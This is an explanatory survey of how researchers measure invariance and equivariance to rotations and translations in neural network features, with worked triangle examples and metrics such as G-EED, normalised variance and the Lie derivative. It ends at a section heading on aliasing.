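# Measuring invariance and equivariance to pose in learned representations

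## Pose, invariance and equivariance

A neural network that takes in images or 3D shapes converts each input into a list of numbers, which it uses for the rest of its computation. This list is called the input's representation, features or latent vector. An object's pose is its position and orientation. When the object moves or turns, its representation may stay the same (invariance), change by a regular rule (equivariance), or change with no discernible rule. Researchers have devised various tests to distinguish these cases.

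Whether invariance or equivariance is desirable depends on the task. A classifier should output "chair" whichever way the chair faces, so invariance suits it. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (Wang, Quercia et al., 2025) points out that detecting objects, outlining them or estimating their pose requires features that keep track of the transformation. Engineers can build either behaviour into a network's architecture, but many instead train an ordinary network on rotated and shifted copies of the data. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) cites recent work in which such networks outperform ones with built-in symmetry when both use the same amount of compute. This kind of training doesn't guarantee that the network respects the symmetry exactly, so researchers have to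 measure how closely it does.

### Rigid transformations and orbits

A change of pose is a rigid transformation: a rotation plus a translation. It moves the object without bending or stretching it.

A rotation of the plane about the origin is specified by one angle θ. If the complex number a + bi stands for the point (a, b), rotating the point means multiplying by e^{iθ}, so a 90° turn means multiplying by i. These rotations make up SO(2), and the rotations of three-dimensional space make up SO(3). Each member of SO(3) is a 3×3 matrix R whose transpose is its inverse and whose determinant is 1, and the determinant condition excludes mirror images. SE(3) also includes translations. Its members send a point x to Rx + t, and specifying one takes six numbers, three for the rotation R and three for the translation t.

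All three sets are groups. Doing one transformation after another gives a transformation in the same set, every transformation has an inverse, and the set includes the transformation that changes nothing. The order of rotations matters in SO(3) but not in SO(2). For example, a 90° turn about the z-axis moves the point (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and a 90° turn about the x-axis then moves it to (0, 0, 1). If the turns are done in the opposite order, the point ends at (0, 1, 0). *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* (2019) gives this dependence on order as a reason equivariance is harder to achieve for SO(3).

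A group acts on a set of inputs if each transformation g in the group sends each input x to an input gx, the identity transformation leaves x unchanged, and applying h and then g has the same effect as applying gh. The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that these transformations can produce from x. In *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) interpret the orbits of rigid objects as shapes. All poses of one mug form one orbit, and all poses of one chair form another. An input's pose is its position on its orbit.

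### The two definitions

Let f be the encoder, meaning the network or the part of it that computes the features. It is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every transformation g and every input x. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x),

where ρ(g), the latent action, is a rule for changing features that depends on g and never on x. If ρ(g) is the identity, the second equation turns into the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance.

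The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Esteves (2020), in *Learning Equivariant Representations*, mentions that some authors say "equivariant" only when the same action applies to inputs and outputs, and "covariant" otherwise. Wang and colleagues accept that invariance is by definition a kind of equivariance, but then oppose the two terms, as many computer vision papers do. In those papers, an "equivariant" representation is one from which the transformation can still be retrieved. Under the strict definition, a network can be perfectly equivariant and contain no information about pose, because ρ(g) = identity satisfies it. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, list this case as a common failure mode of methods that aim at equivariance.

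### Four encoders on one shape

A small example shows how much the definition leaves open. Take the planar shape with points 2, −1+i and −1−i, a triangle that points to the right. Its points lie at distances 2, √2 and √2 from the origin. Here are four ways to encode it:

- The sorted radii: the list of those distances, in order of size.
- The weighted sum m = Σ|p|p, which multiplies each point by its distance from the origin and adds up the results.
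- A constant: the number 1, whatever the input.
- The doubled-angle code m²/|m|, which keeps the length of m and doubles its angle.

The sum in m is weighted because the plain sum of the points is 2 + (−1+i) + (−1−i) = 0, and it stays 0 however the triangle turns. With the weights, m = 2·2 + √2(−1+i) + √2(−1−i) = 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. A 90° turn moves the points to 2i, −1−i and 1−i, and m becomes 2·2i + √2(−1−i) + √2(1−i) = (4 − 2√2)i.

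| Encoder | Before | After 90° | After 180° | Latent action for a turn by θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted radii | (√2, √2, 2) | (√2, √2, 2) | (√2, √2, 2) | Identity |
| Weighted sum m | 1.17 | 1.17i | −1.17 | Multiply by e^{iθ} |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | Identity |
| Doubled-angle code | 1.17 | −1.17 | 1.17 | Multiply by e^{2iθ} |

All four satisfy the definition of equivariance with zero error. The sorted radii carry some information about the shape and none about its pose. The constant carries no information and is the clearest case of collapse, yet it gets the same perfect score as the radii on a test of invariance. The angle of m tracks the triangle's rotation through a full turn. The doubled-angle code also changes as the triangle rotates, but it returns to its starting value after half a turn, so it cannot distinguish a triangle pointing right from one pointing left.

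Both moving codes have counterparts in working systems. *ORD-WM* (2026), a model of how objects move when a robot handles them, encodes each object's point cloud as a set of 3D vectors that rotate exactly as the object does, like m. *EquiVLA* (2026), a framework for robot control models, sorts planar features by frequency. Frequency-0 features are invariant, frequency-1 features turn with the input, and frequency-2 features turn twice as fast, like the doubled-angle code. Fixing an orientation in three dimensions takes two non-parallel vectors, because rotating an object about a single vector leaves that vector unchanged.

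A claim that an encoder is invariant must also specify the group of transformations. Shifting the triangle one unit to the right moves its points to 3, i and −i, with radii 3, 1 and 1. The sorted radii are therefore invariant to SO(2) but not to translations, unless the encoder first centres the shape at the origin.

### When a latent action exists

Some encoders have no latent action. Suppose that one does, and that two inputs x and y happen to have the same features, f(x) = f(y). Then

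f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) = ρ(g)f(y) = f(gy).

So inputs with equal features must still have equal features after both undergo the same transformation.

The converse also holds. If f(x) = f(x′) implies f(gx) = f(gx′) for every g, then we can define ρ(g) as the map that sends f(x) to f(gx). The condition makes this map well defined even when several inputs share the same features. The maps also compose as an action should, since ρ(g)ρ(h)f(x) = f(ghx) = ρ(gh)f(x). Each ρ(g) is defined only on the feature vectors that f produces, which may not fill the latent space.

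Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Transformation Coding*, state this condition and deduce that an encoder that loses no information meets it automatically for any group, because it never gives two different inputs the same features. Its latent action is ρ(g) = f∘g∘f⁻¹, which decodes the features, transforms the input and encodes the result. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) adds that an invertible map has no other possible latent action. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) had already given the formula in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, and concluded that the structure of the latent action deserves attention as well as its existence.

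The corollary guarantees little. Suppose an encoder gives every input its own random code number, and the triangle's four quarter-turn positions receive 17, 3, 88 and 41. A latent action for the 90° turn exists, and it sends 17 to 3, 3 to 88, 88 to 41 and 41 back to 17. But this action is a lookup table with a row for every input, and the triangle's rows don't help predict where the turn sends a square's code.

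It is therefore more informative to ask how simple the latent action is. Marchetti and colleagues set the strictest requirement by fixing the action before training. A looser requirement is that ρ(g) be orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths and angles among feature vectors. For a compact group such as SO(3), any linear latent action becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of coordinates, as Schlesinger and colleagues note. A still looser requirement is that ρ(g) be some linear map, which researchers can then fit to data. *SEIS* (2026), which presents a pair of scores for equivariance and invariance, defines equivariance with a linear map but notes that the theory permits non-linear ones.

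A test for invariance or equivariance will report errors when a representation behaves regularly but not in the way the test expects. Schlesinger and colleagues give the example of the Sobel-X filter, a standard edge detector that responds to changes in brightness from left to right. If the picture turns by 180°, the filter's output turns with it and every value changes sign. This is a valid latent action, but a test that expects the output only to turn will report a large error.

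Assuming a linear rule can mislead in the same way. Suppose an encoder takes m = a + bi and outputs the pair (a³, b³). This loses no information about m, so a latent action exists, which takes cube roots, rotates, and cubes again. But no matrix can do this. The outputs for the triangle at 0° and 90° determine what a matrix for the 45° turn would have to be, and applying that matrix to the output for the triangle at 45° gives only a quarter of the correct value. A poor linear fit is therefore evidence against a linear rule, but it does not exclude a nonlinear one.

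### Objects with symmetry

An object x is symmetric if some rigid transformation g other than the identity leaves it indistinguishable from before (gx = x), as half a turn does to a rectangle. Reflections do not count, because no physical motion of a rigid object carries one out. Several rigid transformations give a symmetric object the same pose, so its poses do not correspond one-to-one with rigid transformations. *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance* (Brégier, Devernay and colleagues, 2016) defines a pose as a distinguishable static state of the object. Each pose then corresponds to the set of rigid transformations obtained by combining any one that produces it with each of the object's symmetries. This set has one member for a toy bunny, three for a rocket with threefold symmetry, and infinitely many for a candlestick. A ball looks the same in every orientation,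 so only its position distinguishes its poses.

An input's symmetry limits what any equivariant encoder can output for it. If gx = x, then f(x) = f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), so ρ(g) must leave the features of x unchanged. For example, half a turn maps the rectangle with corners ±2±i to itself but multiplies m by −1, so m must be 0. The same holds at every angle, so m is exactly equivariant but doesn't show the rectangle's orientation. The sum of the squared points takes a different value for each distinguishable orientation. It equals 12 before the turn, −12 after 90° and 12 again after 180°, when the rectangle looks the same as at the start.

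Kriegler, Beleznai and Gelautz (2026), in *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation*, show what goes wrong when a network has to output a rotation for such an object. A rectangle looks the same at 5° and at 185°, but the rotation matrices differ, so the rotation is not a function of the picture. A network trained to predict it tends towards the average of the valid answers. Restricting the angle to the range from 0° to 180° makes the answer unique but introduces a jump. The rectangle looks almost the same at 179° and at 1°, yet the angles differ by 178°. The remedy is to output sin 2θ and cos 2θ, which is the doubled angle again, and they generalise this to more kinds of symmetry. The problem is common in practice. They count 27 symmetric objects among the 30 in T-LESS, a dataset of objects without distinctive texture.

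### Turning a picture and turning the object in it

So far g has acted on the input itself. This is straightforward for a point cloud, since software can rotate every point. For photographs, "rotation" can mean two different operations.

Rotating an image in its own plane only rearranges pixels, except at the corners, where parts of the image leave the frame. Wang and colleagues note that rotating the image back does not restore them. Rotating the object brings hidden sides into view, and the image does not determine what will appear there. In *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations*, Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023) explain that of all the rotations in SO(3), only those about the viewing axis, which form a copy of SO(2), have a natural action on the image. *Equivariant amortized inference of poses for cryo-EM* (2024), on electron microscope images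 of molecules, relies on this exception, since two projections of the same molecule along the same viewing direction can differ only by a rotation in the plane.

The triangle shows why other turns cause problems. Let its "picture" be its shadow on the horizontal axis, the set of its points' horizontal coordinates. The triangle casts the same shadow, {−1, 0, 1}, whether it is turned by 90° or by −90°. Now turn both by a further 90°. The first shadow becomes {−2, 1, 1} and the second {2, −1, −1}. Equal shadows have become unequal under the same turn, so the existence condition fails before any network is involved. A lossless encoder cannot repair this, because the shadow has already lost the information that distinguishes the two poses.

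In *Defining an action of SO(d)-rotations on images generated by projections*, Legendre, Dao Duc and Miolane (2022) prove the general version. Rotations of an object act on its projected images if and only if any two orientations with the same image still have the same image after every further rotation. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, with a rotation as its compressed code. The data were 2,000 one-dimensional projections of each of three flat objects. For an object built to meet the condition, the network recovered the true pose up to a reflection. For an object that violated it, and for an approximately symmetric real picture, the network confused the poses 180° + θ and 180° − θ. In *Equivariant Neural Networks for Indirect Measurements*, Beckmann and Heilenkötter (2023) derive the matching condition for linear measurements such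 as X-ray scans: anything the measurement cannot detect must remain undetectable after every transformation in the group.

According to *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (2016), the projected images of an object approximately follow a group structure as long as the rotation is small. For larger rotations, a test has to render the 3D model again. Garrido and colleagues built the 3DIEBench dataset this way, with about 2.5 million renderings of 52,472 objects in known orientations. In such a test, f(gx) stands for the features of the new rendering, and some of the measured error may be due to information missing from the original image rather than to the network.

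### Three questions that the tests answer

Testing a representation for pose can mean checking whether the features stay the same when the pose changes, whether the pose can still be recovered from them, or whether they change by a consistent rule. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*. They measure invariance by the distance between the features before and after the input is transformed. Their "informativeness" is how easily a probe, a small trained model, can predict a property of the input from the features. For equivariance, they use two tasks: predicting the transformation from the two feature vectors, and predicting the transformed features.

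Garrido and colleagues would object to counting recoverable pose as equivariance. They argue that predicting the transformation's parameters does not guarantee that a map between the two feature vectors exists. The triangle supports their argument if the encoder outputs m and the shape's largest horizontal coordinate, which are 1.17 and 2 for the triangle. Adding the points 5i and −5i makes a second shape with the same features, because their contributions to m cancel and neither point lies to the right of 2. After a 90° turn, the triangle's features are 1.17i and 1, while the second shape's are 1.17i and 5. Pose can still be recovered exactly from m, but no latent action exists for the features as a whole, because it would have to map the same features to two different results.

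A consistent rule does not imply recoverable pose either. The sorted radii and the constant both transform by the identity, which is a consistent rule, but no probe can read pose from them. More generally, features that stay the same when pose changes trivially follow a consistent rule, and pose cannot be recovered from them, at least for objects without symmetry.

Being able to recover pose from a network's features reveals little about what the network does with it. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) used a linear probe to identify which of nine angles, from 10° to 90°, separated two copies of a handwritten character, given the features of both. The probe scored far above the 11.1% expected by chance for every image encoder tested, but the language models that received those encoders' features failed to use the rotation. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) warns that a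 flexible enough probe can extract information that the model itself never organises or uses. In a harder test, its own linear probes could still recover the viewing direction for seven of eight models at camera positions outside the probes' training range.

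## Comparing features before and after a transformation

The simplest test needs no additional model. The tester applies a known transformation g to each input in a set, runs the network on both versions and measures the distance between the two feature vectors. To test invariance, they compare f(gx) with f(x). To test equivariance, they first choose a latent action ρ(g), then compare f(gx) with ρ(g)f(x). The result depends heavily on how they scale the distance, which latent action they choose and what they average over.

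The triangle with points 2, −1+i and −1−i and a copy twice its size can illustrate these choices. The transformations are turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Rigid transformations never change size, so the two triangles count as different objects. Doubling the size multiplies m = Σ|p|p by four, from 1.17 to 4.69.

### The invariance error and its scale

With m as the encoder, the four turns move the small triangle's features by 0, 1.66, 2.34 and 1.66, or 1.41 on average. The large triangle's features move four times as far, so the average over both triangles is 3.54.

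This number has no meaning on its own. Doubling every feature and halving the weights of the next layer would leave the network's output unchanged, but the error would double. The remedy is to divide by the typical distance between the features of different objects:

E_inv = mean of ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖ / M, where M = mean of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ over pairs of different objects.

Here M is 4.69 − 1.17 = 3.51, so E_inv is 1.01. This means that turning an object changes its features about as much as swapping it for the other object.

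Dividing by M also exposes collapse. The constant and the sorted radii both have a raw error of 0. The radii distinguish the two triangles, so their M is 2.83 and their normalised error is 0. For the constant, M is 0, so the normalised error is 0/0, which is undefined. Some software adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which would give the constant a perfect score, so it is safer to report M as well.

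Dividing by the length of the feature vector does not work as well. For example, the nearly constant encoder 1 + 0.001m has a raw error of about 0.0035 and features of length about 1, so it appears invariant to within half a percent. Dividing by M instead gives 1.01 again, because the small part of the features that varies depends on pose as much as m does. Schlesinger and colleagues had this problem when they divided their error by feature length. Of the four models they compared, an untrained, nearly constant network scored best and a provably equivariant one scored worst.

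### The equivariance error under an assumed latent action

If the tester has a latent action in mind, the matching formula is

E_eq = mean of ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

The table shows the results of both tests for the four encoders from the previous section. The last column is based on the assumption that features turn with the object, so ρ(g) multiplies them by e^{iθ}.

| Encoder | Raw invariance error | Divided by M | Equivariance error, assuming e^{iθ} |
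| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted radii | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Weighted sum m | 3.54 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | Undefined | 1.21 |
| Doubled-angle code | 2.93 | 0.83 | 1.21 |

Three of these exactly equivariant encoders fail the last test because they follow a different latent action from the one it tests for. After a 90° turn, each has an error of √2 (about 1.41), the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1. This is no smaller than the error of an encoder that follows no rule, because unrelated vectors with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

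Schlesinger and colleagues observed the same thing with real filters. They tested a Laplacian filter, an edge detector that responds equally to edges in all directions and is exactly equivariant to quarter turns. When they computed the error assuming that the filter's output does not change, it was 1.49, compared with 1.41 when they shuffled the pairs. The Sobel-X filter, which isn't equivariant to quarter turns, scored slightly better, at 1.40. A low error is good evidence for the assumed action, but a high error is evidence only against that particular action. Even a low error is uninformative if the features have collapsed to zero, since a zero vector satisfies every linear action. The remedies for a wrongly assumed action are to fit the action to data or to use a score that doesn't require one.

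A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel or feature map. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that in steerable networks, a family of equivariant architectures, rotating the image can mix the channels as well as rotate each map. The usual assumption that rotating the image only rotates each map and leaves the channels in order is therefore wrong for these networks.

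Recent papers still report errors without dividing them by any scale. *REViT-v2* (2026), which presents an image network with built-in equivariance to rotations and reflections, reports the mean absolute difference between f(gx) and the transformed f(x). It measures this on 1,024 photographs with an untrained network to isolate the effect of the architecture. *EquiVLA* reports that its changes to a robot control model reduced the error from 7.75 to 0.28, averaged over 500 observations and eight rotations. This reduction is impressive if the two models' outputs have similar scales, but a model can also lower its raw error by producing smaller outputs.

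### Comparing with the orbit average: G-EED

Measuring every distance from f(x) makes the result depend on the starting pose. Suppose a feature is 1 when the triangle points right and 0 in the other three positions. The average change over the four turns is 0.75 starting from the right-pointing triangle and 0.25 starting from any other position. The feature's mean over the orbit is 0.25, and the average distance from that mean is 0.375 for every starting position.

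Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, build this idea into a family of measures called G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED. The tester chooses a finite group G, a latent action ρ, a set of inputs D and a distance m(·,·). Let K be the set of transformations that ρ treats as the identity, and let f̂(x) be the average of f(kx) over all k in K. Then

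G-EED = (1 / |D||G|) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(gx), ρ(g)f̂(x)),

where the sums run over D and G. A larger value means a larger departure from equivariance.

The choice of ρ determines how much averaging f̂ involves. When testing invariance, ρ(g) is always the identity, so K is the whole group and f̂(x) is the average over the orbit. If ρ maps only the 0° turn to the identity, then f̂ = f and the formula reduces to the ordinary equivariance error. The doubled-angle code is an intermediate case because its true action maps both the 0° and 180° turns to the identity. Here f̂(x) averages the features at those two angles, and the G-EED is 0.

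Kvinge and colleagues also divide by M when they test features for invariance. This gives 0.83 for the weighted sum instead of the 1.01 calculated above, so numbers from the two definitions are not interchangeable.

The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in equivariance to 45° turns on rotated handwritten digits. All twenty classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. The features of the equivariant networks were more invariant by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Without the division by M, the equivariant networks' features were more invariant by cosine similarity too. The division may change the ranking because the ordinary networks keep different digits further apart, which raises M and so lowers their score.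 Dividing by M solves the problem of scale, but the result then also depends on how well a network separates objects, which is another reason to report both numbers.

The same experiments produced a realistic case of near-collapse. Kvinge and colleagues also applied G-EED to the networks' output probabilities, without dividing by M. Untrained networks looked far more invariant than trained ones, probably because their output hardly responds to the input. On the internal features, with the division, the untrained networks were much less invariant.

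### Scores for single units

The measures so far treat the features as one vector. Others score each unit, meaning each number in the vector, separately. In 2009, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, borrowed the idea of a firing rate from neuroscience. Their test has four steps:

1. Set a threshold for the unit so that it "fires" on 1% of random inputs. This is its global rate G.
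2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Transform those inputs and record how often the unit still fires. This is its local rate L.
4. Divide L by G.

The best possible score is 100. A unit that fires for every input has L = G = 1 and scores only 1, so dividing by G prevents collapsed units from scoring well. To score the whole network, the team averaged only the highest-scoring units, such as the top 20%. They reasoned that a good network might use some units for identity and others for orientation, and that averaging over all units would penalise it for this. A network can therefore score highly even if many of its units depend strongly on pose.

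A 2009 study tested realistic transformations by comparing each image patch in 60-frame-per-second video with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. In a two-layer network designed to tolerate small shifts, the score for three-dimensional rotation rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In networks without that design, the score rose only modestly with depth. Image networks have changed so much since 2009 that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

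Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, replace firing with variance. They arrange a unit's values in a table with one row per input and one column per transformation, and calculate

normalised variance = (average variance within rows) / (average variance within columns).

The numerator measures how much the unit responds to the transformation, and the denominator measures how much it responds to a change of input. A value of 0 means exact invariance, and 1 means that the transformation and the change of input have the same effect. For the horizontal part of m, the rows are (1.17, 0, −1.17, 0) and (4.69, 0, −4.69, 0), and the ratio is 2.5, so this unit responds more to the turns than to the change of triangle. Multiplying the unit's output by any nonzero factor leaves the ratio unchanged. A dead unit, one whose output never changes, would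 give 0/0, and Quiroga and colleagues assign it a value of 1 so that it does not count as invariant.

Quiroga and colleagues checked their measure by training networks on progressively wider ranges of rotations, shifts and changes of scale, which should make the networks more invariant. The normalised variance showed the expected trend. Goodfellow's score often moved in the opposite direction, but they had estimated its thresholds from a normal distribution to save memory, which may have affected the comparison. They also tried a standard statistical test of whether a unit's average value is the same under every transformation. It classed nearly every unit as not invariant, so it couldn't distinguish slight departures from large ones.

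All unit-level scores depend on how the network divides information among its units. Suppose one unit stores an object's size s and another stores a number p that depends on the object's pose. The first unit is invariant to pose. Another network might store (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2 instead. The distances between feature vectors are the same and the next layer can easily recover s, but neither unit is invariant. *SEIS* argues against averaging over single units because networks often encode geometric information in combinations of units.

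### Matching channels: Bruintjes and colleagues

Rotating an image can swap the responses of a network's channels. For example, if one channel detects vertical edges and another detects horizontal ones, a 90° rotation moves the response from one to the other. A test that compares each channel only with itself will miss this.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, therefore search for the best match. For each channel c, they take its map for the transformed image and compare it with the transformed maps of all channels for the original image:

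equivariance of c = max over c′ of S(f(gx)_c, g·f(x)_{c′}),

where S is a similarity score. Their invariance score compares channel c only with itself. The formula they print for it leaves out the transformation of the map, but their own check, in which a network with rotationally symmetric filters scores as perfectly invariant, makes sense only if they included it. So in most layers, "invariant" here means that the map turns with the image and stays in the same channel. Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because nothing prevents several channels from having the same best match. A high average doesn't prove that the layer follows one consistent reordering of its channels.

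S uses correlation instead of the more common cosine similarity, because cosine similarity depends on the average level of the values. For example, the two-pixel maps (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine similarity of −1, but adding 10 to every pixel gives (11, 9) and (9, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Correlation subtracts each map's average first, so it is −1 for both pairs. The average level differs between layers, which makes cosine scores hard to compare across depths. In a 44-layer network, the cosine scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for the correlation-based scores. However, correlation ignores some real changes, so the score is still perfect if a rotation halves every value in a map.

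The team reported results on five questions:

- **Rotated training data.** They trained small networks on upright digits, on rotated digits with the usual labels, and on rotated digits with labels that included the angle. Rotation equivariance was similar in all three until the late layers. In the early and middle layers it was much higher than invariance, which suggests that the networks hold rotated versions of the same detector in different channels.
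- **Augmentation.** Random crops, which shift the image, raised translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards. So did RandAugment, a mixture of random image changes. Horizontal flips made no clear difference, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it in the middle layers.
- **Capacity.** Networks with up to eight times as many channels per layer showed less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers, though they ended up about equally invariant. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that small networks learn equivariant features because they have to economise. A search over more channels should find better matches by chance, so this bias can't explain the result.
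- **Architecture.** They compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which both process an image as a sequence of patches. The convolutional networks had more translation equivariance in the early and middle layers and more rotation equivariance before the final pooling step, which averages over positions. After pooling, the transformer scored highest for rotation. A score for the final features therefore reveals little about the layers before them.
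- **Accuracy.** Models with more translation equivariance in their early and middle layers tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For rotation there was little relationship before pooling.

The last two results come from the same six downloaded, pretrained models, which may differ in training as well as architecture. The method also works only for transformations that map the pixel grid onto itself, such as quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels.

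### What later measurements found

Measurements from 2026 support the result on augmentation. *SEIS* used small random changes, with rotations of up to 15°, and a score that allows any linear latent action. Training on such changes raised the equivariance score in the deep layers of an 18-layer network from about 0.45 to 0.62, and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41. Schlesinger and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress. Augmentation increased equivariance in the last layer for most tasks, but not for colouring greyscale images. They suspect that colouring relies more on texture than on position.

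The difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and transformers seems to depend on which layer is measured. In *SEIS*, the equivariance of a 101-layer convolutional network fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. A vision transformer started at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and finished at 0.47. The MLP-Mixer rose from 0.36 to about 0.60, so the convolutional network's large early lead had disappeared by the output. The transformer's invariance score never exceeded about 0.06. These results are consistent with Bruintjes and colleagues' findings for the early layers, but don't support a general claim that convolutional networks are more equivariant.

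The effect of capacity is less certain. *SEIS* found similar trends in networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers, but these networks differ in depth, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues varied the number of channels.

### Averages and worst cases

Nearly all of these scores are averages, so they can hide exceptions. If 99 units are perfectly invariant and one has a normalised variance of 2.5, the mean is only 0.025, but a probe might still read the pose from that one unit. An error of 0.8 at one of eight angles and 0 at the rest has the same mean as an error of 0.1 at every angle. *EquiVLA* therefore also plots its error by angle. For the unmodified robot model, the error rises steadily from 0° to 180°, which the overall average of 7.75 doesn't show.

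The remedy is to report the worst case as well as the average. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) defines equivariance error as a maximum. For continuous rotations, it is impossible to test every angle. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026) measures how much motion forecasts deteriorate under 1,000 random rotations, and reports the mean, 95th percentile and maximum. Networks trained with augmentation still had a nonzero maximum, while exactly equivariant networks were stable up to numerical precision. The paper notes that the maximum in a sample is not a guaranteed bound.

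Estimating the maximum equivariance error across rotations takes many more samples than estimating the average. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) measured the share of a model's training loss that came from equivariance error. Ten random rotations were enough to estimate a share of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.0015. But ten rotations have only a 10% chance of including any of the worst 1% of orientations. A thousand rotations will almost certainly include one of the worst 1%, but have only a 63% chance of including one of the worst 0.1%.

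A theorem in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) gives another way to bound the worst case. For each g, transform the input, apply f and then undo the latent action on the output. Averaging the results over the whole group gives a new function that is exactly equivariant. If d is the distance between f and this function, and the actions preserve lengths, then

d ≤ worst-case error over g ≤ 2d.

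The lower bound holds because the difference between f and the averaged function is an average of the errors for individual transformations, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The upper bound holds because the averaged function has no equivariance error, so all of f's error comes from the difference between the two functions. That difference enters twice, once through f(gx) and once through ρ(g)f(x). The bound covers the worst transformation but not the worst object. The distance between functions is an average over inputs, so a network that handles most objects well and fails badly on a few can still have a small d.

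## Measuring the response to very small transformations

The score from a distance test depends on which transformations the tester chooses. Testing quarter turns, for example, doesn't show how the representation responds to a turn of 10°. One way to avoid this problem is to measure how fast the error starts to grow as the transformation increases from zero. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, can calculate this rate.

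### The Lie derivative

Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t, in radians. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rotate the input by t and run the network, which gives f(g_t x).
2. Undo the effect that the rotation should have had on the output, by applying the inverse of the assumed latent action.
3. Find the rate at which the result changes with t, at t = 0.

The resulting quantity is the Lie derivative:

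Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

If the network follows the assumed action, step 2 returns f(x) for every t, so the rate is zero. In a test of invariance, ρ(g_t) is the identity, so step 2 changes nothing.

Turning the triangle from the earlier sections by t multiplies m = 1.17 by e^{it}. If the tester assumes this action, step 2 cancels the factor and the Lie derivative is 0. If the tester assumes invariance, the Lie derivative is 1.17i, so a 1° turn changes m by about 0.02. The doubled-angle code is exactly equivariant, but its Lie derivative is also 1.17i when the tester assumes e^{it}. The Lie derivative therefore handles a wrongly assumed action no better than the distance tests do.

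A rotation of the plane has one direction to test, and a rigid transformation in three dimensions has six. The Lie derivative along any combination of these directions is the corresponding weighted sum of the derivatives along each one.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, condense the result into one number, the local equivariance error:

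LEE = mean over inputs of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

For m under assumed invariance, this is (4 − 2√2)² / 2, or 0.69. LEE is not divided by M, so it changes when the features are rescaled. Dividing by the length of the features instead can reward near-collapse, as it did in Schlesinger and colleagues' comparison of four models. Gruver and colleagues largely avoid the scale problem by measuring classifiers' output probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts LEE to changes in sampling frequency.

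### Splitting the error among layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so a tester can trace the network's total error back to its layers. For a first layer f₁ followed by a second layer f₂,

L(f₂∘f₁)(x) = (Lf₂)(f₁(x)) + J₂ · (Lf₁)(x),

where J₂ is the matrix of rates at which the second layer's outputs respond to its inputs. The first term is the error that the second layer adds. The second term is the first layer's error after the second layer has amplified or reduced it. In a deeper network, each layer contributes one such term, multiplied by the response of all the layers after it.

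These contributions can cancel. If one layer contributes 3 and another −2, the total error is 1, but their absolute values add up to 5. Gruver and colleagues plot the absolute values, so their charts show where errors arise, but the plotted values can add up to more than the total error.

The tester also has to assume a latent action for every intermediate layer. A wrong assumption assigns error to the wrong layers but doesn't affect the total, because the formula undoes the action after one layer and reapplies it before the next. This matters for steerable networks, in which a rotation also mixes the channels.

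Gruver and colleagues applied this analysis to pretrained image classifiers, using at most 100 ImageNet photographs. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from nonlinearities and from downsampling, which reduces the resolution of the feature maps. In vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, the largest share came from the first step, cutting the image into patches. The rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear layers, including self-attention and normalisation.

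Gruver and colleagues also repeated the analysis of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, with other transformations, including rotation and scaling. Convolution is designed to be equivariant only to translation, yet each layer's share of the error was almost the same for every transformation. They concluded that the errors have a common cause, aliasing.

### How aliasing breaks equivariance

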